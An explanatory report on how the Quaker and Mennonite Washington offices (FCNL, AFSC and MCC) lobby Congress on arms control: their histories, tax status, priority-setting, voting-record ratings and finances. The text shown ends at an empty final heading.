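# Quaker and Mennonite Lobbying on Arms Control, and Whether AI Could Have an Equivalent

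## The peace churches and their Washington offices

Two American Quaker organizations, the Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL) and the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), and the Washington Office of the Mennonite Central Committee (MCC) have pressed the US government for decades on nuclear tests, nuclear weapons and military spending. They are long-running examples of a standing lobby, a permanently staffed office that keeps working between campaigns and answers to a lasting community. Whether advanced AI could have a lobby of this kind depends partly on who supports these offices, why they opened, and what American law lets them do.

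### The churches

The "historic peace churches" behind the offices are the Religious Society of Friends (Quakers), the Mennonites, and the Church of the Brethren. According to *Historic Peace Churches* (Gingerich, 1959), all three have held for centuries that the New Testament forbids Christians to take part in war and violence. They came to this view separately. Mennonites descend from the Anabaptists, a radical wing of the 16th-century Reformation. The Brethren began in Germany in 1708. The Quakers began in England in the 1640s with George Fox. According to AP's *Quakers at a glance*, Fox taught that everyone can have a personal connection with God through an "Inner Light", without creed or clergy. Quakers often argue against killing in the same terms, saying that there is "that of God" in every person.

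The common label is much newer than the belief. Mennonite World Review's *Peace churches prepare for war* recounts that 79 representatives of the three churches met in Newton, Kansas, in the autumn of 1935 because their leaders saw another war coming. They called themselves the Conference of Historic Peace Churches and issued a joint statement that rejected violence and declared their allegiance to God, according to the summary in Civilian Public Service's *The Interwar Peace Church Conferences*. Paul Peachey, who updated Gingerich's article in 1990, traces their modern cooperation to practical problems of the two world wars, such as supporting conscientious objectors and providing relief to people the wars had ruined. So the churches first dealt with the government over their own young men, and took up arms control later.

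The three churches share a teaching but do not form a bloc. The encyclopedia article *Peace Churches* describes each as internally divided, with Quakers ranging from fundamentalists to religious liberals. It also ranks Quakers as the most visible of the three in peace activism. Mennonites have kept more distance from other religious groups. Peachey notes that Quakers and Brethren joined the National Council of Churches, while American Mennonites did not.

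All three are small, and the main bodies have shrunk a good deal. Hinshaw (2018), in *Fifty Years of American Quaker Statistics*, counted more than 122,000 Quakers in the United States and Canada in 1964 and about 75,000 in 2014. *North American Quaker statistics 1937*, a Quaker Ranter blog post that draws on the Friends World Committee for Consultation (FWCC), gives slightly higher counts, including 81,392 for 2017. This may not mean that membership has recovered, since Quaker bodies define membership differently and some do not report every year. For the United States alone, FWCC (2022) found 12 percent fewer members and attenders in 2020 than in 2010, and 24 percent fewer congregations, though it warned that its count had missed some. *Update on U.S. Religion Census* (George, 2022) reports that more than 1,000 Quaker congregations were still active.

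The other two churches have lost many members over the past quarter-century. Anabaptist World's *Era of realignment* gives the Church of the Brethren about 72,000 members, down from 135,000 in 2000. Far fewer attend worship. In 2022, when the church's *Yearbook reports statistics for 2022* put membership at 81,345, average attendance was 20,733. Mennonite Church USA fell from 113,972 members in 2001 to 42,237, though many of those who left joined other Mennonite bodies. The largest of these, LMC, has about 25,000 members. The Mennonite Brethren, a separate denomination, have grown to 32,452.

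The Quakers, the Brethren, and the Mennonite and related groups that Anabaptist World covers total roughly 300,000 people, fewer than one American in a thousand. This total leaves out the many Amish, Hutterites and Old Order Mennonites, who also refuse military service but mostly avoid politics. Mennonite World Conference's *Membership, map and statistics* puts 29 percent of the world's 2.03 million baptized Anabaptists in North America, or close to 590,000. Canadians and these stricter groups presumably account for most of the difference between the two totals.

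### How the offices began

AFSC, the oldest of the organizations, began with relief work and help for conscientious objectors rather than lobbying. A group of Quakers in Philadelphia founded it within weeks of the United States entering the First World War in April 1917, because objectors had what AFSC's *History* calls "an urgent need" for alternatives to military service. The law exempted members of pacifist churches from fighting, but local draft boards interpreted it in different ways and ordered many objectors to army camps. One of AFSC's first jobs was to find and visit them in the camps. Other volunteers went to France, where they rebuilt houses and set up a maternity hospital. After the armistice AFSC fed children in Germany and Austria, and in 1947 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with its British counterpart. It now works on federal policy through an Office of Public Policy and Advocacy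 in Washington, which AFSC's *D.C. Peace and Economic Justice Program closes after 25 years* describes as its national presence there.

FCNL also grew out of a conscription law. In 1940 the Friends War Problems Committee worked with the officials drafting the Selective Training and Service Act, which created the first American peacetime draft. The act protected religious objectors more broadly than the earlier conscription law had, and the archivists' guide to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Friends Committee on National Legislation Records* gives the committee most of the credit. The guide may overstate the committee's role, because FCNL staff did most of the arranging of those records, the guide relies on their checklist, and Mennonites and Brethren were asking for the same protection.

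The experience persuaded Quakers that they needed a permanent organization. On June 11, 1943, 52 of them from 15 yearly meetings (regional groups of Quaker congregations) met in Richmond, Indiana, and founded FCNL. Its General Committee had members from the yearly meetings and other Quaker organizations, and E. Raymond Wilson became its first executive secretary. FCNL sent out its first newsletter that November from a basement room in a Quaker meeting house in Washington. The newsletter, reprinted in part in FCNL's *Timely Theme, New Vision* (2026), called the office "a modest effort" to follow what Congress was doing about the organization of peace, immigration, racial justice and conscription.

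Nuclear weapons were missing from that list because hardly anyone outside the secret bomb project knew of them. The hydrogen bomb and proposals for universal disarmament appear around 1950 in the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's listing of FCNL's letters, but many of the folders from those years concern universal military training, a plan to put all young men through compulsory training. FCNL credits its own decade-long campaign with defeating the plan in the House in 1952 and 1955. The letters are good evidence that FCNL worked hard against the plan, but they cannot show that it would have passed otherwise.

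The Mennonites took longer to come to Washington. Their conferences formed MCC in July 1920 to feed hungry people, including fellow Mennonites, in Russia and Ukraine. MCC did relief work for nearly half a century before its Peace Section opened a Washington office on July 1, 1968, during the Vietnam War. Tri-College Libraries' *Mennonite Central Committee Collected Records* mentions a decade of study beforehand, a sign of how unsure Mennonites were that they should address the government at all. The office's original job was to be a "listening post" for the Mennonites, the Mennonite Brethren and the Brethren in Christ, a related denomination. Delton Franz was its first director.

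By its 50th anniversary the office was openly advocating on matters from immigration to diplomacy with "enemy" nations, Eastern Mennonite University reported in *MCC U.S. Washington Office reflects on 50 years of advocacy*. Jim McGovern, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, said at the anniversary party that he had known the office since the 1980s, when he was a congressional aide and worked with Franz. His remarks are fair evidence that the office kept up a contact for more than thirty years, though praise at a party is weak evidence of influence.

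The Church of the Brethren has also had a Washington office, called the Office of Peacebuilding and Policy in recent years. The office is part of the denomination's own staff, so how well it does depends on how well the church does. In its annual report, published in June, the Church of the Brethren (2026) highlighted advocacy for immigrant church members who faced deportation and admitted that a shortage of money had affected personnel and workloads.

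These histories left the offices with different jobs. FCNL exists to lobby. AFSC is a service agency with programs in many American communities and abroad. It also campaigns, but much of that work is aimed at the public more than at Congress. The MCC office speaks for a relief agency, and its particular strength is knowing what MCC's workers and local partners see in the countries where they live. J. Daryl Byler, who directed the office from 1994 to 2007, took letters by Palestinian children to US officials. Theo Sitther, who has worked for both MCC and FCNL, told the anniversary gathering that there was "nothing like" talking with partners where they live and then bringing their concerns into advocacy. Outsiders sometimes confuse the organizations. In July 2026, ABC News' *Quakers, one of the 1st abolitionists, renew their call for resistance* (2026) called AFSC the Quakers' "advocacy arm",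 a description that fits FCNL better.

### Charities and lobbies in the tax code

American tax law gives a practical reason to keep a lobby separate from a service agency. AFSC and MCC are charities under section 501(c)(3), so their donors can deduct gifts. In return, a charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and it may lobby only if lobbying is no "substantial part" of what it does. Congress added that phrase in 1934 without defining how much is substantial.

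In 1976 Congress offered charities, though not churches, a numerical test that they can choose instead. It works on a sliding scale. A charity may spend on lobbying:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends in a year on its charitable purposes
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of everything beyond that, until the allowance reaches $1 million

No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging members of the public to press their legislators. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling once it spends $17 million a year. AFSC spent $37.8 million in fiscal year 2022, so under this test it could have spent at most $1 million on lobbying, less than 3 percent of its total.

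FCNL falls under section 501(c)(4), for "social welfare" organizations. These organizations may lobby as much as they like in pursuit of their purpose, but their donors get no deduction. For someone who itemizes deductions and pays a marginal tax rate of 24 percent, a $1,000 gift to AFSC costs $760 after tax, while the same gift to FCNL costs the full $1,000. FCNL partly offsets this through a sister charity, the FCNL Education Fund, which can take deductible gifts for educational work and runs a guesthouse and learning center on Capitol Hill. MCC has less need of such an arrangement because its Washington office is a small part of a large relief agency, and its lobbying is unlikely to come close to "substantial" by any reasonable definition.

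The definition of lobbying matters as much as the limit on it. Under the Treasury's rules for charities that choose the numerical test, a message generally counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it, so a pamphlet against nuclear weapons in general does not count. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent qualifies as specific legislation once American negotiators begin to work out their position with the other countries.

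### Where Congress can affect arms

A president can do a good deal about weapons without Congress, such as halting nuclear tests or making an agreement that is not formally a treaty. But the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, which is 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent. The House has no vote. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so anyone lobbying for an arms treaty has to win over senators from both parties, often including some who dislike the president who signed it.

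Congress funds weapons programs in two steps. An authorization approves a program and usually caps its cost; for defense, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write one every year. An appropriation then provides the money. Nuclear weapons are funded through two appropriations bills. The defense bill pays for missiles, bombers and submarines, while the energy and water bill pays for the warheads, because the Department of Energy builds them. Opponents of a new warhead therefore lobby a subcommittee that also has to fund dams and laboratories.

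Congress can also attach conditions to the money. It can forbid the use of any funds for a given purpose, hold back part of a sum until the president certifies something, or demand a report first. A ban on spending money on nuclear explosions produces a testing moratorium, a halt to tests without a treaty, and it needs only ordinary majorities if the president signs the bill. (In the Senate it may need 60 votes to get past a filibuster.)

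The Senate's two-thirds rule helps opponents of a treaty. The appropriations process gives opponents of a weapon a new chance each year to cut its funding, and a program that loses its funding once may never get it back. But these opponents usually start from a budget request that already includes the weapon.

FCNL claims successes by both routes. In its timeline, it credits Edward Snyder, Wilson's successor, with leading the effort that cancelled $474 million for the South Vietnamese military in 1974, and it describes itself as "instrumental" in the ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The timeline needs checking against other records, even on simple points such as dates. It lists FCNL's work on the convention under 1992, but the treaty did not open for signature until 1993, and the Senate did not consent to it until April 1997.

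### Direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying and mass mobilization

Direct lobbying means asking legislators or their staff to act on a particular measure, such as by voting for a treaty or cutting a warhead from a spending bill. Much of a Washington office's work is close to this but doesn't concern a particular measure. In 1966 Gene Boardman, a Quaker on a year's residency at FCNL, held nearly 200 meetings with members of Congress and administration officials about relations with China. He had no bill to pass, but by FCNL's account he persuaded the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to hold hearings.

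In grassroots lobbying, an organization tells its supporters about a measure and gets them to write to or visit their own legislators. FCNL has volunteer groups in most states, called Advocacy Teams, that do this. The method depends on having supporters in the right districts. A church of 75,000 with members in many states is better placed for this than its size suggests, though it will have few or no members in some districts.

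Mass mobilization seeks change through large numbers of people, in marches, petitions, ballot measures or civil disobedience. AFSC does more of this than FCNL. ABC News reported that AFSC collected signatures for a "Declaration of Resistance" banner to carry in a parade through Philadelphia for July 4, 2026, protesting deportations and acts of war, among other things. The banner was not tied to a vote in Congress. This method is also legally convenient for a charity, because a march that doesn't call for a particular bill generally doesn't count toward its lobbying limit.

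## How the churches decide what to lobby for, and whom they speak for

FCNL, AFSC and the MCC Washington Office all address Congress on behalf of a religious community, but they decide what to say in different ways. FCNL consults Quaker congregations every two years and needs the agreement of a large governing committee. The other two rely more on the staff who run their relief and peace programs. This affects how fast each can act and how safely it can claim that church members support it.

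### FCNL's two-year cycle

FCNL starts from a standing policy statement, *The World We Seek*, last updated in February 2026. Its 16 pages of numbered paragraphs on war, justice, human potential and the environment cover far more than FCNL could lobby on at once, from animal testing to the Electoral College. The section on preventing conflict includes the sentence "No war is justified." On arms, the statement commits FCNL to eliminating nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. FCNL also wants the United States to take steps toward disarmament on its own, because it believes other countries would follow.

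Every two years FCNL asks Quakers which of these concerns its lobbyists should work on in the next Congress. For the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027, FCNL (2026) wrote to meetings and churches on January 1, 2026, and gave them until April 17 to reply. FCNL's *Priorities Process* (2026) suggests that a group begin with silent worship and then choose, through discussion, up to five priorities of 30 words or less each. Quakers use the word "discernment" for reaching a decision this way, without a majority vote. The group doesn't have to rank its suggestions, but FCNL asks it on the response form to link each one to a section of *The World We Seek*, which keeps most suggestions within positions that FCNL already holds.

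In the previous round, FCNL received more than 1,300 recommendations from 274 groups and individuals in 42 states and Washington, D.C., including a group of middle school students in New Jersey (FCNL, 2024). That is a wide spread for a small church, but some of the 274 were individuals, schools or retirement homes, so probably no more than a quarter of the country's 1,000 or so active congregations took part.

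The replies go to a 13-person Policy Committee appointed by FCNL's General Committee. The members who signed the 2026 letter came from 11 regional Quaker bodies. According to FCNL's *Setting Legislative Priorities*, the committee reads every response and checks each concern against the policy statement and the causes Quakers have historically taken up. It also considers FCNL's staff and budget, what other groups are doing, and whether Congress is likely to deal with the issue.

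These tests give the committee wide discretion. It can drop a concern that many meetings share if no bill is likely to advance or if another organization is already working on the issue. FCNL tells Quakers on its *Legislative Priorities* web page that the priorities "are set by Quaker meetings and churches", which slightly overstates the meetings' role, since they make proposals and 13 people choose among them.

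The General Committee, which has about 200 members, must then approve the recommended priorities or ask for changes. *Thirty Years of MCC-Washington Office* (Eshleman, 2001) describes a committee of 240 members, most of them selected by regional and national Quaker bodies. In 2026 the Policy Committee had a draft by August and planned several listening sessions with General Committee members. Ufford-Chase (2026), the clerk who presides over the General Committee, wrote to supporters that the committee would make its final decision at its annual meeting on November 12–14.

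The General Committee adopted seven "equally important" priorities, which concern war and weapons, diplomacy and aid, the environment, immigration, elections, poverty, and the rights of Indigenous peoples. Guns, the death penalty and abortion are not among them, although FCNL has positions on all three. Artificial intelligence is not among them either, although FCNL adopted a policy on it in 2025 and the preamble mentions it.

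The priority on arms changed considerably during the process. For 2025 and 2026, FCNL had committed to "dismantle militarism at home and abroad" and to work for the elimination of both conventional and nuclear weapons. The August draft of FCNL's *Legislative Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026) began with the role of Congress in military decisions and called for an end to military aid to other countries. The final version begins with a broader aim, "End war and military conflicts", but calls only for less military aid and for restrictions on existing and new weapons. All three versions include the elimination of nuclear weapons. The changes after August suggest that the later stages of the process involve substantive editing.

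A lobbyist still can't tell from this list which bill to support. The guidelines for meetings say that the priorities will identify topics and leave out the details, and the final preamble lets FCNL respond to crises and opportunities "as Way opens", a Quaker expression for acting when a path becomes clear. So members help choose the subjects, but staff must judge whether, for example, a cut to one missile program is worth a month's work.

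### What agreement gains and costs

Discernment is easiest where Quakers already broadly agree, as they do on war, and it was much harder on abortion. FCNL's policy statement used to say that Quakers were "not in unity" on abortion, so FCNL took no position and did not lobby. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, FCNL heard from Quakers around the country, who overwhelmingly wanted it to speak up (FCNL 2024). "Our silence was deafening," said Bridget Moix, FCNL's general secretary. Friends Journal's *Abortion* page lists a viewpoint article titled "Quakers Must Take a Position on Abortion".

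FCNL consulted Quaker meetings in early 2023 and received more than 300 responses. DiMenichi reports in *Friends Committee on National Legislation Approves Policy on Abortion* that the General Committee approved a policy that November, seventeen months after the Dobbs ruling. If Congress had been about to pass an abortion law in the summer of 2022, FCNL would have had no position on it.

The delay gave FCNL a policy that members who disagree about abortion could accept. It supports a legal right to decide, opposes criminal penalties, and acknowledges that Quakers "have come to different conclusions" about abortion itself. A majority vote in July 2022 would have been quicker, but it might have left the losing side paying for a lobby that worked against them. FCNL depends on the same few congregations for decades, so losing some of them could harm it more than missing a vote in Congress.

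The consultation also helps FCNL find people to lobby with. After the 2024 round, it urged groups to send their priorities to their members of Congress and offered a sample letter. A meeting that has spent an evening arguing about immigration or military spending is presumably more likely to write than one that gets an unexpected request. In comments that FCNL chose to publish, several groups said the exercise had brought their members together.

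FCNL avoids most of the delay on arms because it has settled its general positions in advance, so it can oppose a new warhead without a new consultation. Delay is a bigger problem when the question is new or when a regional body has to act for itself. In an epistle from its annual session, the North Pacific Yearly Meeting of Quakers admitted that it had "struggled" to reconcile its wish to respond quickly to threats to democracy with a discernment process it considered precious. It still approved support for a lawsuit to keep immigration agents out of places of worship.

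AFSC organized its Washington office in 1982 and tried putting lay people in charge of it, but gave up after two years. James Matlack, the director, told Eshleman that the supervisory committee resigned in frustration because it couldn't plan the office's work in advance. By 2000 Matlack instead consulted 12 to 14 program desks at AFSC's Philadelphia headquarters and the senior manager responsible for programs. He called this consultation "on-going and constant". The arrangement can keep up with Congress, and the desks' staff know their subjects, but Quaker meetings have no regular part in deciding what to lobby for.

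### The Mennonite "listening post"

The Mennonites who planned the MCC office wanted it to be even more careful about speaking for the church. Rachelle Lyndaker Schlabach, the office's director at its 50th anniversary, recounts in Mennonite World Review's *Eyes, ears — and a voice — in Washington* that Mennonite leaders testified to congressional committees on conscientious objection 13 times between 1940 and 1967. In May 1967 Congress nearly put objectors under military control, which helped convince Mennonites that they needed "eyes and ears" in the capital.

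The founders of the Mennonite office were unsure whether it should speak for the church. William Keeney, who drafted the founding document, later said that church leaders were supposed to do the talking. Guy Hershberger, an influential Mennonite writer, had argued in 1951 that a lobby run by the church would be "a perversion" of its role, and he supported the new office only reluctantly. The founders hoped that the office would find a distinctively Mennonite way of addressing the state, speak only where the church was united, and have little to do with other lobbies. They also wanted Mennonites to take up the needs of the poor, minorities and people in countries at war, not only those of their own young men.

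Kenneth Eshleman, a political scientist at Messiah College in Pennsylvania, thinks that the last of these hopes made the others unrealistic. The wider the range of issues, the less likely Mennonites were to agree on them. The founding document was also contradictory. The office was to make no pronouncements, yet it was supposed to become expert on policy and explain Mennonite concerns to officials, and people who do that are unlikely to remain neutral observers for long. Early in 1969, within a year of the opening, Emmett Lehman, who had supported the idea, warned Delton Franz that the office would be exceeding its role if it mainly served the church's activists or tried to shape the church's positions. In 1977 MCC's Peace Section advised the office to join coalitions "rarely and slowly", but the office had few staff and little money, so it needed other groups for information as well as influence.

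In practice the staff chose the issues, in consultation with MCC administrators and the people who ran its programs in the United States and abroad. J. Daryl Byler, Franz's successor, told Eshleman in 1998 that field experience, rather than denominational statements, drove the work. Redekop (1994), in *The Politics of the Mennonite Central Committee*, gives an example. In May 1994 MCC sent a Senate hearing written testimony supporting a ban on land mines and asked Congress to extend it to cluster bombs, while it was also cooperating with a mine-clearance group in Laos. A church assembly can pass a general resolution on peace but is badly placed to decide whether a land mine bill should cover cluster bombs.

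Abortion was again an exception. The office almost never took it up, and its staff gave Eshleman several reasons: the main Mennonite statements opposed most abortions without calling for a law, the staff doubted that a suitable law existed, and MCC's field workers seldom raised the matter. In 1993, however, Franz asked readers of the office's newsletter to oppose a federal bill that might have expanded abortion rights. Ten years later, Mennonite Church USA rejected most abortions but discouraged its members from lobbying to restrict them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mennonites Approve Dual Policy on Abortion*. Mennonites thus had a religious objection to using the law against abortion, as well as a practical reason to avoid arguing about it.

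### What the voting records reveal

The newsletter, the *Washington Memo*, regularly published how members of Congress had voted on issues that mattered to the office. Eshleman collected these records for 355 votes from 1970 to 1997 and sorted the votes by subject. Defense and military matters made up 41 percent, domestic justice 31 percent, international peace and justice 18 percent, and other domestic issues such as guns and the environment 10 percent. He then calculated how often the average member of each party had voted the way the office wanted, and compared the results with ratings by other religious groups, including the Christian Coalition, a conservative lobby.

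| Lobby and years | House Democrats | House Republicans | Senate Democrats | Senate Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, 1970–1980 | 67.7% | 30.2% | 74.4% | 39.3% |
| MCC, 1981–1988 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 69.5% | 29.4% |
| MCC, 1989–1997 | 75.0% | 18.9% | 73.5% | 19.4% |
| MCC, 1970–1997 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 72.7% | 30.5% |
| FCNL, 1981–1988 | 67.4% | 19.2% | 70.2% | 25.1% |
| FCNL, 1989–1998 | 68.6% | 18.9% | 73.4% | 18.5% |
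| Christian Coalition, 1995–1996 | 17.6% | 88.6% | 12.7% | 86.3% |

The average Democrat agreed with the MCC office more often than the average Republican did, in both chambers and in every year the office published a voting record. FCNL's figures are similar, so its elaborate consultation seems to have made little difference to which party agreed with it. Eshleman attributes the decline in Republican agreement, which matters most for arms treaties, mainly to the party becoming more conservative. Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon who was close to a pacifist, voted with the office 85 percent of the time over 25 years. In 1997 his Republican successor did so on 3 of 10 votes.

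The scores probably exaggerate the distance between the parties. The staff picked a few "water-shed" votes each year, which are more likely to divide Congress than routine ones. They also rated only House members whose districts had at least five or six *Memo* subscribers, about 140 members in the 1990s. Still, FCNL rated the whole House and got nearly the same result.

The choice of issues also affected the scores. In 1986 Ron Sider, a seminary professor, and others founded Just Life, a political action committee that combined peace and poverty issues with opposition to abortion. House Republicans scored 46 percent on its record for 1988 and 1989, more than twice their usual score from the Quakers or Mennonites. Abortion accounted for a third of the votes it counted, so much of this support came from Republicans who may have disagreed with it about weapons.

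Most Mennonites favored a different party from their office's usual allies. In a 1989 survey, 71 percent of those with a political preference were Republicans and 25 percent were Democrats. They had favored George H. W. Bush over Michael Dukakis in 1988 by 72 to 27 percent, while Bush won about 54 percent of the national vote. The share of Republicans was almost the same in a 1972 survey, at 69 percent, so the gap predated the Reagan years.

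Party loyalty, however, is only a rough guide to what Mennonites thought about the office's issues. On capital punishment, 40 percent agreed with the office and 34 percent disagreed. Far fewer agreed with it on welfare, where only 20 percent wanted higher benefits. Neither survey included a direct question about military spending, one of the office's main concerns, so these figures don't show how many Mennonite Republicans wanted a smaller defense budget.

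More than 70 percent of Mennonites nevertheless favored the office's work in 1989, about 17 percentage points more than in 1972. Eshleman suggests that many of them knew little about its positions. In 1997 the *Memo* had only 1,256 subscriptions, including 110 for institutions such as churches, schools and libraries. Its readers clustered around Mennonite colleges, denominational offices and MCC's headquarters. Other Mennonites may have liked having an office in Washington while basing their votes on taxes or the size of government.

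Byler thought the gap would look smaller if Eshleman counted work that never came to a vote in Congress, such as getting licenses to ship aid abroad or bringing MCC workers to meet officials. Few Mennonites objected to either. This reasonably explains why members supported the office, but it is weak evidence that they supported its positions on weapons.

### Generals without armies

Political scientists had noticed the same pattern in larger churches. James Guth and his co-authors, whom Eshleman quotes, argued in the 1990s that mainline Protestant leaders with liberal views on welfare and foreign policy often became "generals without armies", because most of their church members were conservative Republicans. A senator who knows that church members disagree with their lobbyist has no reason to fear losing their votes by refusing the lobbyist. The senator may not even learn much from the lobbyist's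 visit about what voters want.

Allen Hertzke, who interviewed 30 religious lobbyists for a 1988 book, had already explained why an office might differ from its members without misrepresenting anyone. By his account, church lobbies also represent their denominations' institutions, a theological tradition, and a worldwide constituency of relief workers, missionaries and foreign church members. For example, a Mennonite farmer in Kansas may want a bigger defense budget, but the lobby may also speak for MCC's partners in a country where American bombs have fallen, who may not want one and have no U.S. senator to represent them.

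Hertzke makes a stronger case that such an office is legitimate than that it is powerful. People abroad can't vote in American elections, and a theological tradition isn't an electoral constituency. Some politicians say they listen to churches for reasons other than numbers. According to Heidebrecht (2016), in *Reframing Mennonite Political Engagement as Christian Formation*, the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau told Mennonites that he valued their spiritual contribution and would have been less interested in them as "merely a group of 160,000 or less." But politicians are usually polite to visiting church groups, so such a compliment shouldn't count for much unless a change in policy accompanies it.

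The charge also applies less clearly to FCNL. Eshleman had no survey of Quakers comparable to the Mennonite ones, and FCNL at least asks its congregations what they want. But Quakers choose whether to answer, and a conservative meeting that dislikes FCNL can ignore the letter. Broad agreement among the groups that reply may therefore be weak evidence of what the others think.

Some of the sharpest doubts about the Mennonite office came from inside the church. In 1964, before the office existed, three Mennonite leaders advised church members who planned to vote to give most weight to civil rights and nuclear war. Most of the readers who wrote in about the advice objected, some because they read it as an endorsement of the Democrats and others because they opposed voting. Thirty years later John Redekop, a Canadian political scientist who wrote for a Mennonite Brethren journal, asked whether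 MCC had gone beyond what its churches had authorized. He estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the *Memo* dealt with American politics. After reading it for hours at a time, he could see how a theology of peace might turn into "a virtually secular critique" of budgets, trade and health care.

In 1994 Congress heard two different Mennonite positions on health care. The MCC office was asking legislators to support bills for universal health insurance, while Mennonite Mutual Aid, another agency of the same churches, was lobbying for an exemption from part of the proposed system. Redekop thought this was the first time two Mennonite agencies had argued their differences in front of Congress.

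Redekop did not think MCC should leave politics. Its handbook from the 1970s included attempts to influence public policy, so a broad reading of its mandate allowed much of what it was doing. He also pointed out that Mennonites had negotiated with governments for centuries to get privileges for themselves, and seemed troubled by the practice only once it mainly benefited other people. His criticism was partly about tone. He thought MCC staff talked too little about sin and atonement, which made them sound like social activists to members who cared about both.

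Paul Heidebrecht, who directs a peace center at a Mennonite college in Ontario, has tried to avoid the argument by changing what counts as success. Drawing on the work of MCC's office in Ottawa, he argues that political work should aim mainly at "polity influence, not policy influence", meaning its effect on the church. To lobby on a bill, Mennonites have to decide in some detail what they believe about it. MCC staff once testified against loopholes in a Canadian bill on cluster bombs, and they and other groups got the government to remove a single word. In Heidebrecht's view, the effort was still worthwhile because it made a peace church work out what its convictions required.

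The history of the offices gives this some support. John Lapp, a former head of MCC, also thought the offices might have done more for the conscience of the church than for any particular cause. But Heidebrecht gives little evidence of how much ordinary members changed, and a lobby judged only by its effect on its own supporters could count as a success even if it lost every vote. His best examples are also changes in policy, such as MCC's 1979 agreement with the Canadian government on private refugee sponsorship. The agreement let MCC's churches help more than 80,000 refugees, and hundreds of other organizations signed similar ones. William Janzen, the first director of the Ottawa office, reported in 1995 that constituents often asked him whether his work changed government policy.

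## What has kept the offices open for decades

FCNL is now 83 years old, AFSC is 109, and the MCC Washington Office is 58. All three have worked through long periods when few Americans thought about nuclear weapons. A peace lobby has trouble raising money at such times because everyone benefits from a safer world, including people who give nothing, a problem the economist Mancur Olson made famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Churches partly solve it because their members have other reasons to give. A Quaker may feel obliged to support a peace lobby whatever its chances of success, and may hear about it from people she sees every Sunday. FCNL's *2026 Report to Yearly Meetings* (2026), for example, went to Quakers as they gathered for their annual sessions, while a secular group has to find its audience some other way.

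### Donors, bequests and buildings

Gifts from living donors and foundations pay for most of FCNL's work. Amor's *Annual Report FY 2025* lists contributions as 67 percent of the income of FCNL and its sister organizations, investments and other income as 16 percent, bequests as 12 percent, and rent and lodging as 4 percent. One couple in San Antonio told FCNL that they pay for their monthly gift with side jobs such as pet-sitting. FCNL also has much richer supporters. FCNL's *Speaking Up for Peace, Justice, and Our Democratic System* reports that by the end of 2025 its $20 million capital campaign had raised $9.3 million from 74 donors, an average of more than $125,000 each.

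AFSC is about twelve times the size of FCNL's lobbying arm. The figures below come from FCNL's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* and AFSC's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2026).

| | FCNL lobbying arm, year to June 2025 | AFSC, year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.3 million | $59.1 million |
| Spending | $3.9 million | $47.1 million |
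| Share of spending on pay and benefits | 69% | 64% |
| Share of spending on fundraising | 29% | 10% |
| Net assets at end of year | $7.3 million | $182.8 million |

FCNL spends a large share of its budget on fundraising because it has to keep asking thousands of people for money to stay independent of any single church or foundation.

Bequests can decide whether AFSC has a good year. They rose from $7.4 million in 2024 to $19.0 million in 2025, almost a third of that year's revenue, and AFSC went from an operating deficit of $3.2 million to a surplus of $12.0 million. Without the increase in bequests, the surplus would have been about $400,000. Nobody can plan on such gifts in a particular year, but an organization that has asked for them for decades will usually receive some.

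AFSC's savings also help it through bad years, though less than their size suggests. Its net assets would cover almost four years of spending, but donors have restricted $82.3 million of them, and AFSC must keep $35.0 million of that permanently. Each year it withdraws 4.5 percent of its endowment's average value, which paid for 8 percent of its spending in 2025. At the same rate, FCNL's endowment, $11.5 million at the end of 2025, would provide about $520,000 a year, enough to pay several lobbyists but not to run the whole organization.

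FCNL also owns property on Capitol Hill, where it took in its first outside tenant, a Christian environmental group, in 2025. But its sister charity, which can do less lobbying, holds much of the organization's wealth. Granted AI's *Fcnl Education Fund*, a profile in a grants database, lists $37.3 million in assets for the charity, compared with $13.6 million for the lobbying arm. FCNL tells supporters that it most needs gifts to the lobbying arm, which donors can't deduct from their taxable income.

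The MCC Washington Office belongs to a relief agency, so people who give to feed refugees also help pay for a lobbyist in Washington. The few subscribers to its newsletter could hardly have supported the office on their own. But an office funded this way also suffers when its parent organization is in trouble, as the Church of the Brethren's office has.

### Checking the million-dollar quarter

Legis1, a website that summarizes lobbying disclosures, reports that FCNL spent $1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 and had 23 lobbyists. If the $1 million figure is right, it must cover far more than visits to Congress. FCNL's lobbying arm spent $3.86 million in total in the year to June 2025, or about $970,000 a quarter, including more than $1.1 million a year for fundraising. According to its tax return, "only a small portion" of the legislative team's work is direct lobbying.

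One possible explanation is that the official form lets organizations choose among three accounting methods, one of which uses a tax-code definition of lobbying that includes appeals to the public. FCNL may also be counting time that its sister charity pays for. Either way, the $1 million is better read as a broad measure of FCNL's political work. It is also high for FCNL, whose 84 filings since 2003 total $57.3 million by Legis1's count, an average of about $680,000 each.

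FCNL named fewer lobbyists in 2026, with 16 in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter and 17 in its report for the second. Its young assistants serve for 11 months, so turnover might have raised the 2025 count for a few months.

Both reports cover seven issue areas, including immigration, farm policy and Native American affairs. Ten of the 17 lobbyists worked on defense in the second quarter, but their list included Pentagon spending, the use of troops in law enforcement, draft registration and a bill called the AI Guardrails Act as well as nuclear weapons. FCNL's foreign policy list had more than 20 measures on war with Iran and only a couple on nuclear arms control. The $1 million a quarter therefore covers much more than nuclear lobbying.

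AFSC's accounts don't list lobbying separately but include it somewhere in program spending. The tax authorities class AFSC as an "association of churches", so it can't choose the numerical lobbying test and must follow the vaguer "substantial part" rule.

### People who stay and people who pass through

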